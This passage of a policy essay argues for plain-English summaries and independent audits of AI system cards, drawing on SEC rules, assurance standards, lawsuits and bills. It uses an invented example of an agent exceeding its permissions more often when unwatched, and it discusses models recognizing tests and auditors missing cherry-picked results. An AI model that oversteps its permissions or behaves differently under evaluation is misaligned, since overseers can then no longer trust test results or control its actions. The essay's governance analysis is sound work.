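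This is harder for system cards because their readers face different decisions, whereas investors all face much the same one, whether to buy at a given price. Materiality depends on readers' decisions, so the drafters would have to say which decisions count. They could list whether and in which setting to use the model, and whether a regulator should step in.

A rule for AI safety summaries could borrow the SEC's writing principles and the two-page limit it has set since 2020 for summaries of long risk sections. But a short, plain summary can still leave out the worst result. The rule could also require the summary to cite the table behind each claim, give the worst result along with the best, and use a number instead of a word like "rarely" wherever the table has one.

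Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly in October 2026, gives an early idea of how the SEC's rules affect an AI developer's prose. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of its 335 pages cover risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic warned that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" limits how well it can assess safety. A plainer version would be "Our models may realize that we are testing them, so our tests may not show how they behave in use."

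In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The plain English rule calls for the active voice in that part of the filing, but SEC staff said they would tolerate an occasional passive verb. This is one critic's reading of one filing, but it suggests that copying the SEC's rule unchanged would not produce a short or blunt account of AI risk.

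To test clarity, a regulator could put questions to readers, as with the US mortgage forms. It might ask, "In 100 unattended runs, about how many times would you expect the agent to exceed its permissions?" A reader who saw only "rarely" might guess two or three. Readers should get close to 20 after reading this version:

> The agent exceeded its permissions in about one run in eight during supervised tests and about one in five when nobody was watching.

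Reader testing takes time at every release, and fixed questions miss new dangers. Using the same questions for every developer would spread the work, and the regulator could add questions after each serious incident. A readability score takes less time but would rate the original sentence as better.

### Checking it

Rules for AI safety documents can borrow from auditing the duty to compare a document's summary with its body. The international auditing standard is a better model than the American one because it covers information that is obscured and requires the auditor to tell readers about uncorrected misstatements. A reviewer could read a system card in a few days, so the duty would be a small burden.

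Developers may resist outside review of their summaries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that the two sides may disagree about which findings belong in a summary, and that the dispute could delay publication or lead to relevant context being cut. It recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It would also help to set a deadline for the summary. If the two sides still disagreed by then, the developer would publish its summary and the reviewer would publish the objection next to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already allowed similar independence by giving METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and letting it publish without their approval.

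Sustainability assurance provides the model for testing claims. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, already suits AI, but the company sells AI audits and so has an interest in this conclusion.

Testing every sentence of a long system card would be too expensive, so someone has to choose which claims to test. When companies choose for themselves, they tend to buy narrow assurance, as in the sustainability market. The rule could instead require testing of every figure that a release decision depends on, plus a few claims that the reviewer picks after seeing the logs. The reviewer needs some choice because a fixed list will always lag behind new risks.

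How thoroughly auditors check claims matters as much as which claims they check. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The example needs the second level, at which auditors examine samples of test logs and repeat some of the company's own tests. The proposal lists cherry-picking of favorable results among the faults auditors can detect at that level.

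Unlike checking records, repeating the tests works even if the logs are gone. In 200 new supervised runs of the same model, a reviewer would expect about 26 violations instead of the 12 in the table. But the reviewer needs the same version of the model and the same test. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors at this level still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

### Penalties for a misleading summary

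The SEC can delay a share sale if the prospectus is badly written. The state laws on AI safety documents give regulators no similar power to delay a model's release, and rely on penalties afterwards.

Congress is considering a stronger approach. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by two House members on 23 July 2026, would require model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. Representative Josh Gottheimer considers outside audits insufficient by themselves and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. His proposal concerns the models' safety, but if an agency reviewed models before release, it could presumably also return an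 unclear summary, as SEC staff return a draft prospectus. Delaying a useful model because its summary is unclear might seem excessive, though, and the SEC seems to have used this power sparingly.

Lawsuits are the other possibility. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents carried out. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state accuses the company of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. The state relies partly on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its conduct and give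 up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The state's claims are allegations, and they concern testing and security more than the wording of a system card. But the case shows that a state can sue over misleading safety claims without waiting for an investor to lose money.

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued five developers. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order blocking the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The suit therefore seeks far more than disclosure. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property, which an advocacy group may struggle to show.

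Severe penalties can also make developers say less, so the rule would have to list the results they must publish and make omitting any of them a violation too.

### Where the analogy is weak

NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a US government report, calls financial auditing an obvious reference point for AI. But auditors can check profits against accounting rules, and nobody has written equivalent rules for judging whether an AI system is safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, does not define what score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

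The FRONTIER Act would call for that judgment anyway. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary by Amuse on X, licensed organizations would decide whether the very largest developers' frameworks can hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Unless the government defined "acceptable", two of these organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, as two practitioners could about the claim "We are a leader in safety."

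It would be more realistic to begin with claims that can be checked against set criteria. "The agent exceeded its permissions in 32 of 250 runs" needs definitions of a run, a permission and a valid reason for discarding a run. With those definitions, a reviewer can check the claim, but readers must still decide whether 12.8 percent is safe. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature standards could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. His warning applies more to a fixed limit on violations than to a rule on how to count them.

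Test results also go out of date quickly. Last year's profit stays the same, but an AI agent changes whenever its developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues say an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. If the developer lets the agent send email, for example, the 12.8 percent result would lapse until someone repeats the test.

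Even a fresh result may not describe real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. The problem is worse if models can recognize tests, as Anthropic warns its own may. A model might learn to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. A reviewer could then confirm every number in the table and still give readers the wrong idea of how the agent behaves.

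Few organizations can do the work. In November 2026 OpenAI named four that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get model versions, source code, test data and discussions with staff, depending on the evaluation. Amuse on X fears a bottleneck and imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The bill's drafters share some of this concern, since the bill would have a government watchdog study the market for assessors every year.

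Reviewers also need confidential access, which the developer controls. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In the invented example, a message between two engineers about dropping "weird" runs might be the quickest way to find the missing 50, but an assessor without access to messages would not see it.

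Reviewers' dependence on fees from the companies they review is a problem in the other regimes too, but it is worse here because the reviewers are small. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. They model their plan on the German inspection association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler explosion in 1865. A similar body for AI could collect fees from all developers and assign the reviewers, so that no developer could replace one it disliked. ISSA 5000 already allows a third party to hire the practitioner.

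A company that hides its prices is protecting its profits, but some AI safety results, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. Readers therefore depend on the reviewer more than investors depend on an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarized or redacted report and giving the full one to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Readers still need to know where text is missing, and METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some context without marking each omission. A rule could require every omission to be marked and the reviewer to state that the missing text would not change the summary's message.

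Finally, the plain English rule works alongside investors' right to sue, but most readers of a system card are not investors. That difference has narrowed. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, when it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors can now sue over a misleading prospectus from either company. They might also sue over a misleading system card if it affected the share price, though this is an inference from the anti-fraud rules. Securities law would still not help a hospital whose records the agent opened without permission.

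### Lost precision, templates, false comfort and cost

The plain version in the example is more precise because it gives a rate, "about one run in eight", instead of "rarely". Technical staff may still object that plain summaries lose precision, and the objection is stronger when a result depends on several conditions, such as which filters were on and how many attempts the tester made. Automatic summaries of company reports omit many such qualifications, and hurried human writers may do the same. The rule could allow a longer summary where a condition changes the result, and the reader test could include a question about that condition. Specialists would still have the full body of the document.

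It is harder to prevent companies from complying by filling in a template. Companies' prose got plainer after the 1998 rule and then became less plain again, and thezvi calls prospectuses mostly repetitious boilerplate. For AI, *Evaluation Cards* warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high score for complete documentation as evidence that the tests were good. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that disclosure duties should aim at substantive safety outcomes instead of requiring lists of metrics with little practical value.

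Requiring numbers offers some protection against boilerplate, because a developer cannot copy another company's violation rate or count of discarded runs without making a false statement. Karnofsky thinks critics should pay less attention to gaps in early safety frameworks and more to how often companies revise them and whether they list and eventually resolve key open questions. A reviewer could report both each year. If the text never changed while the models did, that would be a fair sign of boilerplate.

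The false comfort objection is the most serious, since the auditing and sustainability regimes both suffer from it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes how the gap could arise with AI. Auditors may be unable to test the system itself and so give assurance only on the company's internal controls, while the public expects the system to be safe. A better label would help only if readers understood it. The rule could instead make the reviewer write something like this under the summary:

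> We checked both violation rates against the developer's logs. We did not judge whether these rates are safe. We did not check any other claim on this page.

Reader tests should cover this statement too. If many readers still thought the reviewer had declared the model safe, the regulator would have evidence that the check was doing harm, and could change the wording or remove it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level could cost $1 million or more. A company at the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million could afford $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, though it would pay that again for each major release.

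Delay is the greater burden, because a second-level audit takes months. Checking everything before release would hold back useful models, but checking everything afterwards would be too late for the supervised agent, which should not have passed the 10 percent limit. A compromise is to check the figures that decide a release before it happens and the rest within a few months. A reviewer might need only days to count the runs in the logs and ask about the missing 50, but the release could still be delayed if no reviewer is free when the developer is ready.
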